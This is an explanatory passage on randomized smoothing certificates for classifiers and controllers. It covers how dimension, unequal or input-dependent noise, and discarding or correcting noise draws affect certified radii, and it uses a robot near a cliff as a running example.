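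The arithmetic of the cat region explains how noise can hide such a spike. Suppose an action earns 1 point if it lands within 1 unit of zero, half a point anywhere beyond 20, and otherwise nothing. Without noise, the best action is zero. Once σ exceeds 1.48, aiming at zero earns less than half a point on average, and the best policy is to aim far out on the plateau beyond 20. If the designer then switches the noise off, the policy still earns half a point, although aiming at zero would now earn a whole one. If the policy has to keep its noise for a certificate, the plateau is the better choice, and the lost half point is part of the performance given up for the certificate.

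## Why do the guarantees weaken in high dimensions?

The certified radius for Gaussian noise, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), does not contain d, the number of coordinates in the input. Only the noise along the line between two inputs affects the radius, so the same σ and probabilities give the same radius for an input of three numbers and for an ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers.

Dimension still matters in two ways. The radius is an ℓ2 length, so a fixed radius allows less change per pixel as the number of pixels grows. The formula also takes p_A as given, but p_A depends on how well the base classifier handles noisy inputs, and every extra coordinate adds noise.

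### Small changes to every pixel

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms belong to a family. For any p of at least 1, the ℓp size of a change δ is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

As p grows, the ℓp norm gives more weight to the largest changes. In the limit, written ℓ∞, the norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget may alter every pixel at once, each by up to the full budget.

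A perturbation that changes each of the d coordinates by e has ℓ∞ norm e but ℓ2 norm e√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For any p above 2, the guaranteed ℓp radius is R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows all of them to change by about 2.3 of 255 brightness levels. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows a change of only 0.33 of a level in each. Stored pictures use whole levels, so the resulting ℓ∞ guarantee, which limits only the largest change to any value, covers no actual change to an ImageNet picture. The ℓ2 guarantee still covers a change of one level in any 16,000 of the values. To cover a one-level change in every value, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 1.52. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.5.

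They suspected that other noise distributions might suit other distance measures, as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for ℓp distances with p above 2, a very large class of noise distributions can do little better than the Gaussian. The class includes any noise that draws each coordinate independently from the same continuous, symmetric distribution with variance σ².

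The proof uses a base classifier that only adds up the coordinates. Take x as the origin, and let S be the sum of the d noise values. The classifier answers A if the sum of its input is at most s₁ and B if it is at least s₂, with the two thresholds chosen so that A has probability p_A at x and B has probability p_B. An adversary who adds e to every coordinate moves the sum by de. A and B draw level when de reaches (s₁ + s₂)/2, so no certificate can allow a larger e than

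(s₁ + s₂)/(2d).

The thresholds cannot be far out, because independent noise values partly cancel. S has variance dσ², so its typical size grows only as √d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far from its mean, gives s₂ ≤ σ√(d/(2p_B)) and a matching limit for s₁. The adversary's changes all point the same way and add up to de. The largest tolerable e therefore falls as 1/√d. Since the attack has ℓp size e·d^(1/p), the certified radius is at most

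σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

The Gaussian radius depends on d in the same way. With two classes, this limit is 1.7 times the Gaussian radius at p_A = 0.9 and 3.0 times at p_A = 0.99. For a narrower family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, a sharper estimate gives a ratio of about 3.4 at p_A = 0.999. A better noise distribution might increase the radius by such a factor, but moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet shrinks the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of seven.

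Uniform noise does much worse. If the noise in each coordinate runs from −b to b, the noisy copies fill a cube. Adding e to every coordinate shifts the cube, and the shifted cube overlaps only a fraction (1 − e/(2b))^d of the original. Kumar and colleagues show that this limits the ℓp radius to 2b/d^(1 − 1/p), even if p_A is almost 1. The ℓ1 limit doesn't depend on d, which is consistent with uniform noise working well against ℓ1 attacks. But uniform noise with σ = 0.25 cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.016 on CIFAR-10, while Gaussian noise with 100,000 samples can reach 0.95.

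These limits depend on p_A, so a noise distribution could still do better than others if it gave classifiers a higher p_A. But when Kumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise of several shapes with the same standard deviation, the shape had almost no effect on p_A.

Blum, Dick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ℓ∞ attacks on high-dimensional images at about the same time, and a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues also noted the problem. The results of Kumar and colleagues apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities at x. A method that uses more information about the base classifier can give stronger guarantees.

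### How long the noise is

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, which gives the distance of 97 already mentioned for an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25. The length varies between draws by only about 0.2, so nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the original picture, and almost none land near it.

Yihan Wu and colleagues (2021) derived a limit on the ℓ2 radius from this length. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

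r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the length that a fraction p of the noise draws stay below. Xia and colleagues describe the result as an ℓ2 radius that falls as 1/√d.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the radius does not have to fall as d grows, because the typical length of the noise grows as √d and cancels the 1/√d factor in the limit. For an ImageNet picture with p_A = 0.999, Ψ⁻¹ is about 390σ, so the limit is about 5.0σ. That is above both the 3.1σ given by the ordinary formula and 3.81σ, the most CERTIFY can return from 100,000 samples. The limit becomes severe only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows. Xia and colleagues plot the limit with σ = 1/√d, which fixes the length at about 1 and gives a limit of about 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.013 for ImageNet.

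The guarantee therefore depends on how much noise the base classifier can tolerate as d grows. If each class occupies a region of fixed size, the length of the noise vector that the classifier can tolerate is fixed too. Mohapatra and colleagues study a class that fills a ball of radius 1, with one rival class outside. Like the cat region on a line, this class disappears from the smoothed classifier's predictions when there is enough noise. That takes σ = 0.65 in three dimensions but only σ = 0.14 in fifty.

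With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest ball that holds every possible picture has radius √d/2, the distance from the middle of the range to a corner, so it grows with d. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a class confined to such a ball loses all its certificates once σ reaches about 0.71, in any number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues still certified ImageNet pictures at σ = 1, so their base classifiers must assign classes to points far outside the range of real pictures.

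### Do larger pictures tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues argue that the tolerable σ grows with resolution. They show a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large picture but not in the small one, because neighbouring pixels in the large picture share much of the same information.

A smoothed classifier for small pictures with noise scale σ can be turned into one for pictures with twice the side length. We add noise of scale 2σ to the larger picture, replace each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average, and pass the result to the small classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the small classifier still receives noise of scale σ. The class probabilities are therefore unchanged, but the noise scale has doubled, so the certified ℓ2 radius doubles too.

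In this construction, doubling the side length doubles both R and √d, so the ℓ∞ radius R/√d stays the same. The larger picture is therefore as well protected as the small one, measured by change per pixel. But the construction can't use any detail that the small picture lacks, and fine detail is usually the reason for working with larger pictures.

To test the argument, Kumar and colleagues first shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and trained separate classifiers for each size. At σ = 0.12, p_A rose enough with resolution to offset the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p), as Cohen and colleagues would expect. They then compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The median picture's ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the radii for large p fell almost as fast as the formula allows.

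The datasets in the second comparison differ in difficulty as well as resolution, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The comparison also keeps σ fixed, while the argument is about raising it. Cohen and colleagues report accuracies at several noise scales, which allow a rough check of the argument.

| Pictures | σ | Typical length of the noise | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
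| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 14 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 55 | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 97 | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 388 | 44% |

The noise a classifier can tolerate can't be a fixed total length. ImageNet classifiers do better with noise of length 97 than CIFAR-10 classifiers do with noise of length 55, despite having a hundred times as many classes. But the tolerable σ doesn't seem to grow as fast as √d either. If it did, σ = 1.75 would be as easy on ImageNet, whose pictures are seven times as wide, as σ = 0.25 is on CIFAR-10, yet ImageNet accuracy has already dropped to 44% at σ = 1. Part of that gap comes from the harder task. Real classifiers appear to lie between the two extremes, with an ℓ2 radius that holds up well as d grows and an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks.

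### Actions with many coordinates

Unlike neighbouring pixels, extra coordinates in an action need not carry redundant information. A robot arm with ten joints that commits to ten moves at a time chooses 100 numbers. Suppose its plan is safe if it is within ℓ2 distance 1 of an ideal plan, and the controller aims exactly at the ideal plan and adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each number.

Each number is almost certain to be accurate to within 0.5, but the typical length of the noise across all 100 numbers is 0.1 × √100 = 1, and 48% of the plans land outside the safe ball. The share of unsafe plans rises abruptly, from about 3 in 100,000 with 50 numbers to 91% with 120. A controller that discarded unsafe plans and drew again would get a safe plan on about half its draws with 100 numbers, but on only about three in ten billion with 200.

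The shape of the safe region matters as much as the dimension. If the only danger were a flat boundary at distance 1, like the cliff edge, noise in the other 99 directions would be harmless and the risk would be negligible. The risk would also be negligible if each number only had to stay within 1 of its own target. Noise becomes dangerous when there is a limit on a combined total, such as the arm's overall error or the total load on its base.

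Reducing the noise solves the safety problem but weakens the guarantee. With σ = 0.074, only about one plan in a million is unsafe. A controller that chose a single number could use σ = 0.2 at the same risk, so its failure probability would have a Lipschitz constant (0.4/σ) just over a third as large.

The theorem is also very pessimistic when the safe region is a ball. If an adversary shifts the intended plan by 0.18 at σ = 0.074, the theorem guarantees only that a risk of one in a million rises to no more than one in a hundred. The actual risk rises to about one in 100,000. In 100 dimensions, nearly every noise draw is almost at right angles to the shift, so the typical distance from the ideal plan grows only from 0.74 to about 0.76. The theorem's bound covers the worst case, a flat boundary, where the shift moves the plan the full 0.18 closer to the boundary.

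### Learning more about the base function

Collecting evidence that rules out the flat boundary can give a larger radius. The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes one such method, double sampling. It measures the base classifier under a Gaussian-like distribution and again under a truncated distribution, then computes the radius from both results.

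For the safe ball with σ = 0.1, 48% of all draws are unsafe, but none of the draws shorter than 1 are. If a flat boundary caused the same overall risk, about 48% of the short draws would be unsafe too, because the length of a Gaussian draw is independent of its direction. Measuring the risk among short draws as well as the overall risk therefore distinguishes the two hazards.

According to Kumari and colleagues, double sampling can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, but it needs extra computation. This growth can't hold for every base classifier, because the ordinary radius is already exact for a flat boundary. The method helps if the classifier's mistakes happen mainly on the longest noise draws.

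*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead assumes that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz. It uses this assumption to derive a new certified radius and to explain why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks better than their certificates guarantee. As a simple case, suppose a class score between 0 and 1 has Lipschitz constant L. Averaging over noise cannot increase L, so the smoothed score changes at a rate of at most L or 0.4/σ, whichever is smaller. At σ = 0.5, knowing L improves this linear bound only if L is below 0.8, and the provable bounds on L for ordinary large networks are far higher.

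### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Xia and colleagues instead split the picture into two smaller ones, sending some pixels from every 2 × 2 block to one and the rest to the other. Two classifiers label the two smaller pictures under separate noise, and the system returns the class with the highest total probability. Their method, dual smoothing, is unrelated to the similarly named method of Sun and colleagues, which chooses σ for each picture.

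Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class A. If all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up, the attacks on the two smaller pictures must have ℓ2 lengths that add up to at least

s = σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

to change the answer. The pixels don't overlap, so the length of the whole attack is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. It is smallest when the adversary splits s evenly, which gives a certified radius of s/√2. With σ = 0.5 and both probabilities at 0.9, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing.

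Xia and colleagues say that their upper limit on the radius falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two smaller pictures, instead of as 1/√d. With two equal halves, this is 2.8/√d, which has a better constant but falls at the same rate.

Even the better constant is a smaller gain than it seems, because each classifier has to reach 0.9 with half the pixels. If the two halves are nearly identical, as in a smooth picture, ordinary smoothing could use noise of √2σ and average the halves to bring the noise back down to σ. It would then reach the same p_A, and its radius would also be √2 times as large. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements over ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but these may come more from how well the smaller classifiers train than from overcoming the problem of high dimensions.

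Projected smoothing assumes that natural pictures vary in far fewer than d independent ways. Kumari and colleagues report that reducing the number of dimensions improves the guarantee in theory and can also reduce computation. The simplest version projects the picture onto a flat k-dimensional subspace and smooths it there. The projection removes any part of an attack that is perpendicular to the subspace, so that part can be any size without affecting the prediction. The certified region is therefore something like an endless cylinder rather than a ball, and has a far greater volume.

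The projection neither helps nor hinders an adversary who attacks within the subspace. Projected Gaussian noise keeps the same σ in each remaining direction, so if a base classifier already ignored the other directions, ordinary smoothing would give it the same radius inside the subspace. The projection also removes whatever the subspace fails to capture, and accuracy falls if that includes the detail that separates two classes.

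### Unequal noise

A designer can also keep all the dimensions but treat them differently. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) develops noise with a different scale in each coordinate. If coordinate i has scale σᵢ, dividing every coordinate by its own scale turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing. With two classes, the answer is then safe against any change for which

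√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Adding more noise at the edges of a picture, where it may do little harm to accuracy, extends the guarantee to larger changes there. The radius in the worst direction depends on the smallest σᵢ, so an adversary who knows the scales will concentrate changes on the pixels with the least noise.

Kumar and colleagues ended their paper by recommending noise that depends on the input, but this has not removed the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that if the certificate has to hold for the worst possible base classifier, varying σ between inputs never gives a larger radius than keeping it constant. For a fixed ratio between the noise scales at two inputs, the two noise distributions become easier to tell apart as d grows.

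## What happens near a sharp hazard?

The robot at the cliff aims to stop at distance x from the edge and falls with probability Φ(−x/σ). The Lipschitz theorem limits how fast this probability changes as the aim moves, but not the probability itself. Near the edge, adding noise makes the probability less sensitive to the aim but also makes a fall more likely.

### Level and slope

The table describes a robot that aims 1 unit from the edge. The last column gives how far from the edge it would have to aim to keep its total risk below 1% over a million stops.

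| σ | Risk at 1 unit | Slope at 1 unit | Steepest slope anywhere | Distance needed for a million stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 divides the steepest slope by four but multiplies the robot's risk by about 5,000. It also raises the slope at the robot's aim, because the curve is steepest at the edge and more noise spreads the steep part outwards until it reaches the robot. As long as σ is smaller than the distance from the aim to the edge, adding noise increases both the risk at the aim and its sensitivity to small errors in the aim.

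Noise spreads out the jump in failure probability, which still climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 but takes a distance of 4.65σ to go from 1% to 99%. At the edge itself, the probability is one half for every σ, because half of all draws fall short and half go over. The noise adds as much risk on the safe side as it removes beyond the edge, but a robot that can locate the edge never aims beyond it, so the noise only adds to its risk.

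### A margin that grows with time

Because each stop uses a fresh draw, the small risks accumulate. To keep the total below 1% over a million independent stops, each stop can carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. That is roughly Φ(−5.6), so the robot must stay 5.6σ from the edge. For the same total risk, one stop needs a margin of only 2.3σ, a hundred stops need 3.7σ and ten thousand need 4.8σ. The bell curve's tail falls so quickly that going from one million stops to two million adds only about 0.12σ.

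Because of the same thin tail, a small loss of margin greatly increases the risk. If the robot drifts one σ closer, to 4.6σ, its chance of falling at least once in the million stops rises from 1% to about 87%.

Reducing σ shortens the margin in proportion. At σ = 0.5 metres the robot stays 2.8 metres from the hazard, and at σ = 0.05 metres it can come within 0.28 metres. But the Lipschitz constant rises from 0.8 to 8 per metre. The product of the margin and the constant is about 2.2 for any σ, so changing σ never reduces both.

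A hazard on each side is worse. On a ledge between two drops, the robot must aim at least about 5.7σ from each edge to keep the same total risk, so a ledge narrower than about 11.5σ has no safe place to aim. The ledge is a bounded region like the ones Mohapatra and colleagues studied, which shrink as the noise grows and finally vanish. On a ledge 2 metres wide, σ can be at most about 17 centimetres, and the Lipschitz constant is then at least 2.3 per metre.

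Because the risk rises gradually, a robot that doesn't know where the edge is can use its safe stops as evidence about closer targets, but that evidence is limited. Suppose it has stopped safely a million times at one target. With 95% confidence, its failure probability there is at most 3 in a million. The sharper form of the theorem then guarantees that the failure probability one σ closer to the edge is at most about 2 in 10,000. This guarantee comes from experience alone, but it still allows about 200 falls in a million stops at the closer target. The gradual rise also gives no warning if the robot records only whether it fell, because the first sign of it is a fall.

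### Learning to walk beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use a small simulated task to show how learners respond to their own noise. An agent walks across a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the direct line between them. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. To explore, it moves in a random direction with probability 0.1 instead of making the move it estimates to be best.

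Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, learn different routes. Q-learning estimates the value of each move assuming that all later moves will be the best available. It learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and its random moves sometimes make it fall off. Sarsa estimates the value of each move from what the agent actually does next, including random moves. It learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and scores better during training, although Q-learning's route is better for an agent that makes no random moves.

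The detour has the better expected score. Beside the cliff, one random move in four leads over the edge, so each step there has a 2.5% chance of a fall, and ten such steps end in a fall about 22% of the time. Falls take away an average of 2.5 points per step beside the cliff, while an extra step on safe ground loses 1 point.

Sutton and Barto add that if the random moves gradually die out, both methods end up on the edge. A rough calculation shows when the switch should come. A detour one row further from the cliff takes two extra moves. Ten steps along the edge cost less than that in falls once the share of random moves is below about 0.8%. So the right distance from a hazard depends on how much noise the agent will keep, and a policy chosen for its performance without noise can be a bad one to smooth afterwards. A robot that needs its noise for a guarantee should learn as Sarsa does. (The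 simulated agent learns all this by falling repeatedly and starting again, which a real robot can't do.)

### Less noise near the edge

Turning the noise down as the robot approaches the edge restores the full jump in failure probability there. Suppose σ always equals the distance to the edge divided by 5.6. The failure probability is then about one in 100 million for any target on the safe side, whether it is a millimetre or ten metres from the edge. But a target a millimetre beyond the edge gets equally little noise, so it fails almost every time.

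A lower limit on σ prevents this, but the slope of the failure probability at the edge is always 0.4 divided by the σ used there. If the noise falls to 5 centimetres at the edge, the slope there is as steep as it would be with 5 centimetres of noise everywhere.

This calculation relies on knowing that the hazard is a single straight edge. The theorem has to cover hazards of any shape, and its proof compares two bell curves of the same width, for which the worst-case region is a half-space. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out the worst-case region when the widths differ. If the noise is narrower at the second input, the region is a ball centred beyond the second input on the line from the first. If the noise is wider there, the region is everything outside a ball.

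How much the risk can grow depends heavily on the number of coordinates, d. Reducing the noise at a fixed input from σ₀ to σ₁ makes the bell curve denser at its centre by a factor of (σ₀/σ₁)^d, and no region's probability can grow by more than that factor. For a robot that chooses one number, halving the noise around a fixed target can at most double its risk. If it chooses ten numbers, the risk can grow by a factor of up to about 1,000. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, even a 5% cut in the noise makes the factor so large that the bound is of no practical use.

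For example, a base classifier could answer "dog" for every point within 26.6 of a CIFAR-10 picture and "cat" everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, the length of the noise is typically 27.7 and hardly varies, so the classifier labels only about one noisy copy in a thousand "dog". Reducing σ by 5%, to 0.475, lowers the typical length to 26.3. The classifier then labels 79% of the copies "dog", so the majority answer for the same picture changes from "cat" to "dog".

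Súkeník and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how much σ may differ between two inputs. The table gives the smallest ratio of the lower σ to the higher one at which the input with the higher σ could still be certified.

| Pictures | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

Below these ratios, no certificate based on the class probabilities can cover the second input, however close the two inputs are. Higher ratios don't guarantee a certificate, because the table doesn't account for the distance between the inputs, and covering that distance requires ratios even closer to 1.

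Súkeník and colleagues also give a valid radius for noise that varies slowly. They require σ to change by at most a factor of exp(rR) between two inputs a distance R apart, for some fixed rate r. At each distance, checking the largest and smallest σ this rule allows is enough, because any σ in between is easier to certify. The radius is the largest distance up to which the worst-case classifier cannot overturn the answer in either check.

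In the experiments, r was 0.01 or 0.02, and σ was larger for pictures far from their nearest neighbours in the training data. A rate of 0.01 is so slow that σ could fall only to 57% of its value between an entirely black CIFAR-10 picture and an entirely white one, which are about 55 apart. The method did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by certifying radii beyond the sampling limit for constant σ, but generally did worse at σ = 0.5. It did not significantly change accuracy or the imbalance between classes, and numerical problems ruled out using it on ImageNet.

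Larger pictures are farther apart, so σ can change more between them, but they also need more noise to reach the same radius per pixel. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that, with both effects included, the permitted rate falls as 1/d. The permitted relative difference in σ between two typical pictures then falls as 1/√d.

Several published methods searched, for each test picture, for the σ that gave the largest radius, then applied the ordinary formula. The formula assumes that an attacked version of the picture would get the same σ, but the system would search again and might find a different one. Súkeník and colleagues consider those results invalid, and report that Alfarra and colleagues, who had proposed one of the methods, later acknowledged the problem and changed their method. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* raises the same objection to noise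 that depends on the input.

### Zones of constant noise

The theorem still holds inside any region where σ is constant. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) used this by assigning a constant σ to a ball around each test picture as it arrived and storing the balls. The answers then depend on the order of the pictures, which an attacker could manipulate. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a secure building. The camera would have to keep its stored balls for its whole working life, because a restart would let attackers prepare against its earlier answers.

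Sun and colleagues need no such memory because they certify the choice of σ along with the label. Their proof compares only inputs that get the same σ, so the limits of Súkeník and colleagues don't apply. Outside the certified region, σ may vary freely.

For the robot, this would mean dividing the plateau into two zones, with σ set to 50 centimetres when the robot aims more than 3 metres from the edge and 5 centimetres when it aims closer. The failure probability is Lipschitz within each zone, but the guarantee does not hold across the boundary between them. If the robot aims 3.01 metres from the edge, its certificate extends only 1 centimetre towards the edge.

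Reducing the noise at the line does no harm at the cliff, because the risk drops from about one in a billion to practically nothing. But suppose there is an unknown pothole 10 centimetres wide exactly on the line. A robot that aims just outside the line hits it 8% of the time, while one that aims just inside, where the noise is lower, hits it 68% of the time. Reducing the noise is safer only if the robot is aiming at a safe place, and the robot has no way to check this near an unmapped hazard.

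### Discarding dangerous draws

A robot with a map can instead keep σ constant and redraw the noise whenever it would put the robot less than, say, half a metre from the mapped edge. If the map is right, the robot never falls. A guarantee matters only if the map may be wrong, so suppose the ground has crumbled and the real edge is now 60 centimetres inside the mapped one. With σ = 0.5 and a target 1 metre from the mapped edge, the robot goes over with probability 0.063 if it redraws, compared with 0.21 if it accepts every draw.

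Khilji and colleagues describe a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs, so the theorem doesn't directly limit how fast its reported probability can change. Suppose 90% of the remaining inputs get the label "cat". The reported probability is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy input is kept and then labelled "cat" is only 0.09. The theorem limits how fast this second probability can change when the original input moves. The reported probability is the second probability divided by the probability of being kept, which also changes.

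They prove that the ordinary bound still holds for the ratio if the set of retained points is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The robot's retained stops are all those beyond a fixed line, so they form a convex set. If the robot moves its target 10 centimetres closer, its failure probability rises from 0.063 to 0.079, which is below the theorem's upper bound of 0.092.

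The spread of the retained draws gives an intuition for this. Moving the centre of the noise multiplies the density at each point by an exponential of a linear function, whether or not any draws are discarded. If the retained set is convex, the retained draws are no more spread out in any direction than the original bell curve, so this factor varies no more across them than across the full bell curve. If the retained set has separate pieces, the draws may be much more spread out, and moving the centre slightly can shift a lot of probability from one piece to another.

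Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The system keeps only draws on which the classifier is more than 90% confident, and these are the points below −1, all labelled "left", and the points above 1, all labelled "right". Suppose the input is −0.1. A draw lands below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9), or 0.184, and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1), or 0.136. The share of retained draws labelled "left" is

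0.184 / (0.184 + 0.136) = 0.576.

The ordinary radius formula gives Φ⁻¹(0.576), about 0.19, which is too large here. The situation is symmetric about zero, so the majority changes from "left" to "right" at zero, only 0.10 away. At 0.01, well inside the supposed radius, the answer is already "right". The retained draws in this example have about 2.5 times the variance of the original noise.

An obstacle in the middle of a robot's path has the same effect. Suppose a tree stands between −1 and 1, with road on its left and a ravine on its right, and the robot discards every draw that would steer it into the tree. When the robot aims at −0.1, it ends up in the ravine 42% of the time. At a target of 0.1, the ordinary bound would allow at most 50%, but the true figure is 58%. The tree splits the region of allowed draws in two, whereas a cliff on one side would leave that region convex.

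In more extreme cases, the error has no limit. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any reported share between one half and 1, some filter produces that share at an input arbitrarily close to where the answer changes. If the example's filter kept only points beyond 3 in either direction, an input 0.33 from zero would have a 90% majority and a supposed radius of 1.28. The system would keep only about one draw in 230.

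### A certificate from joint probabilities

The repair leaves the system as it is and changes only the calculation. Let s_A be the probability that a draw is both retained and labelled A, and s_B the same for the runner-up. A point is in the region "retained and labelled A" or it isn't, wherever the noise is centred, so this region is an ordinary base function and the theorem applies to it. The valid radius is

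R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

The filtered system's answer stays the same within R because dividing s_A and s_B by the same probability of survival doesn't change which is larger. In the one-dimensional example, R is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2, or 0.10, which equals the true distance. For the system that discards nine draws in ten, s_A is 0.09 and s_B is at most 0.01, so R is at least 0.49σ, whereas using the 0.9 share among surviving draws would give 1.28σ.

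The same reasoning limits the failure probability among retained draws. From the probabilities at a target of −0.1, the theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that a draw at the new target is retained and in the ravine, and a lower limit on the probability that it is retained and on the road. At a new target of 0.1, these limits are 0.184 and 0.136, so the failure probability is at most 0.576, which is also its true value.

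To estimate the joint probabilities, the system has to include rejected samples in the total. Khilji and colleagues draw a fixed number of samples and divide by that number, so the certificate needs no more runs of the network than the invalid calculation does. Drawing until a fixed number of samples had been accepted would need a different statistical analysis.

The error affects AuditVotes, a published smoothing method whose image classifier keeps only draws with more than 90% confidence, about half of them on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the published calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60%. The valid calculation gave 32%, lower than the 39% the same network reached without a filter. A search around 128 pictures, chosen without looking at the classifier's answers, confirmed a changed label inside the claimed radius for 12 of them. This shows that the errors occur in practice, but the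 result comes from a small selected group of pictures and one trained network.

For some filters, a bound on the spread of the retained draws gives a better certificate than the joint probabilities do. In one example, the filter keeps only the draws in two narrow parallel bands. The bands together are not convex, but the spread of the retained draws does not exceed σ in any direction. The true distance to a change of answer is 0.100. The certified radius is 0.041 using the joint probabilities and 0.095 using the spread, while the ordinary formula gives 0.119, which is too large. On 2,000 CIFAR-10.2 pictures with a learned filter of this type, the joint probabilities certified 725 pictures at radius 0.2 and the spread certified 892. Smoothing without a filter certified 948, so the filter is a poor way to get larger radii. A robot, however, discards draws to avoid carrying them out.

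### Correcting a draw instead of discarding it

A robot can also keep every draw and correct the dangerous ones. If the noise would put it less than half a metre from the mapped edge, it stops at exactly half a metre. This correction is a fixed rule that depends only on the noisy stopping point, not on the robot's target, so it counts as part of the base function and the theorem applies unchanged. The rule can also be random, as long as its randomness doesn't depend on the target.

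Moving dangerous draws, unlike discarding them, works for sets of any shape. At the tree, the robot can move each dangerous draw to the nearer side. It then enters the ravine with probability 0.46 if it aims at −0.1 and 0.54 if it aims at 0.1, which is exactly the theorem's limit.

Unlike the safety barrier in the earlier example, the correction must not use the intended target, and its rule must stay the same when the target moves. A robot that redraws its map from a camera picture at every new position may apply a different rule at each one. For the same reason, Khilji and colleagues' theorems exclude filters that change with the input.

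Correcting also has a disadvantage when the map is wrong. With σ = 0.5 and a target 1 metre from the mapped edge, the robot moves 16% of its draws to the half-metre line. Those stops are all safe if the real edge is less than half a metre from the mapped one, but the robot falls at every one of them if the ground has crumbled past the line. If the ground has crumbled by 60 centimetres, the robot that corrects its draws falls with probability 0.21, as often as if it had no map, while the robot that discards them falls with probability 0.063. Discarding is therefore safer at a cliff with a straight edge, where the retained set is convex and the theorem covers both methods.
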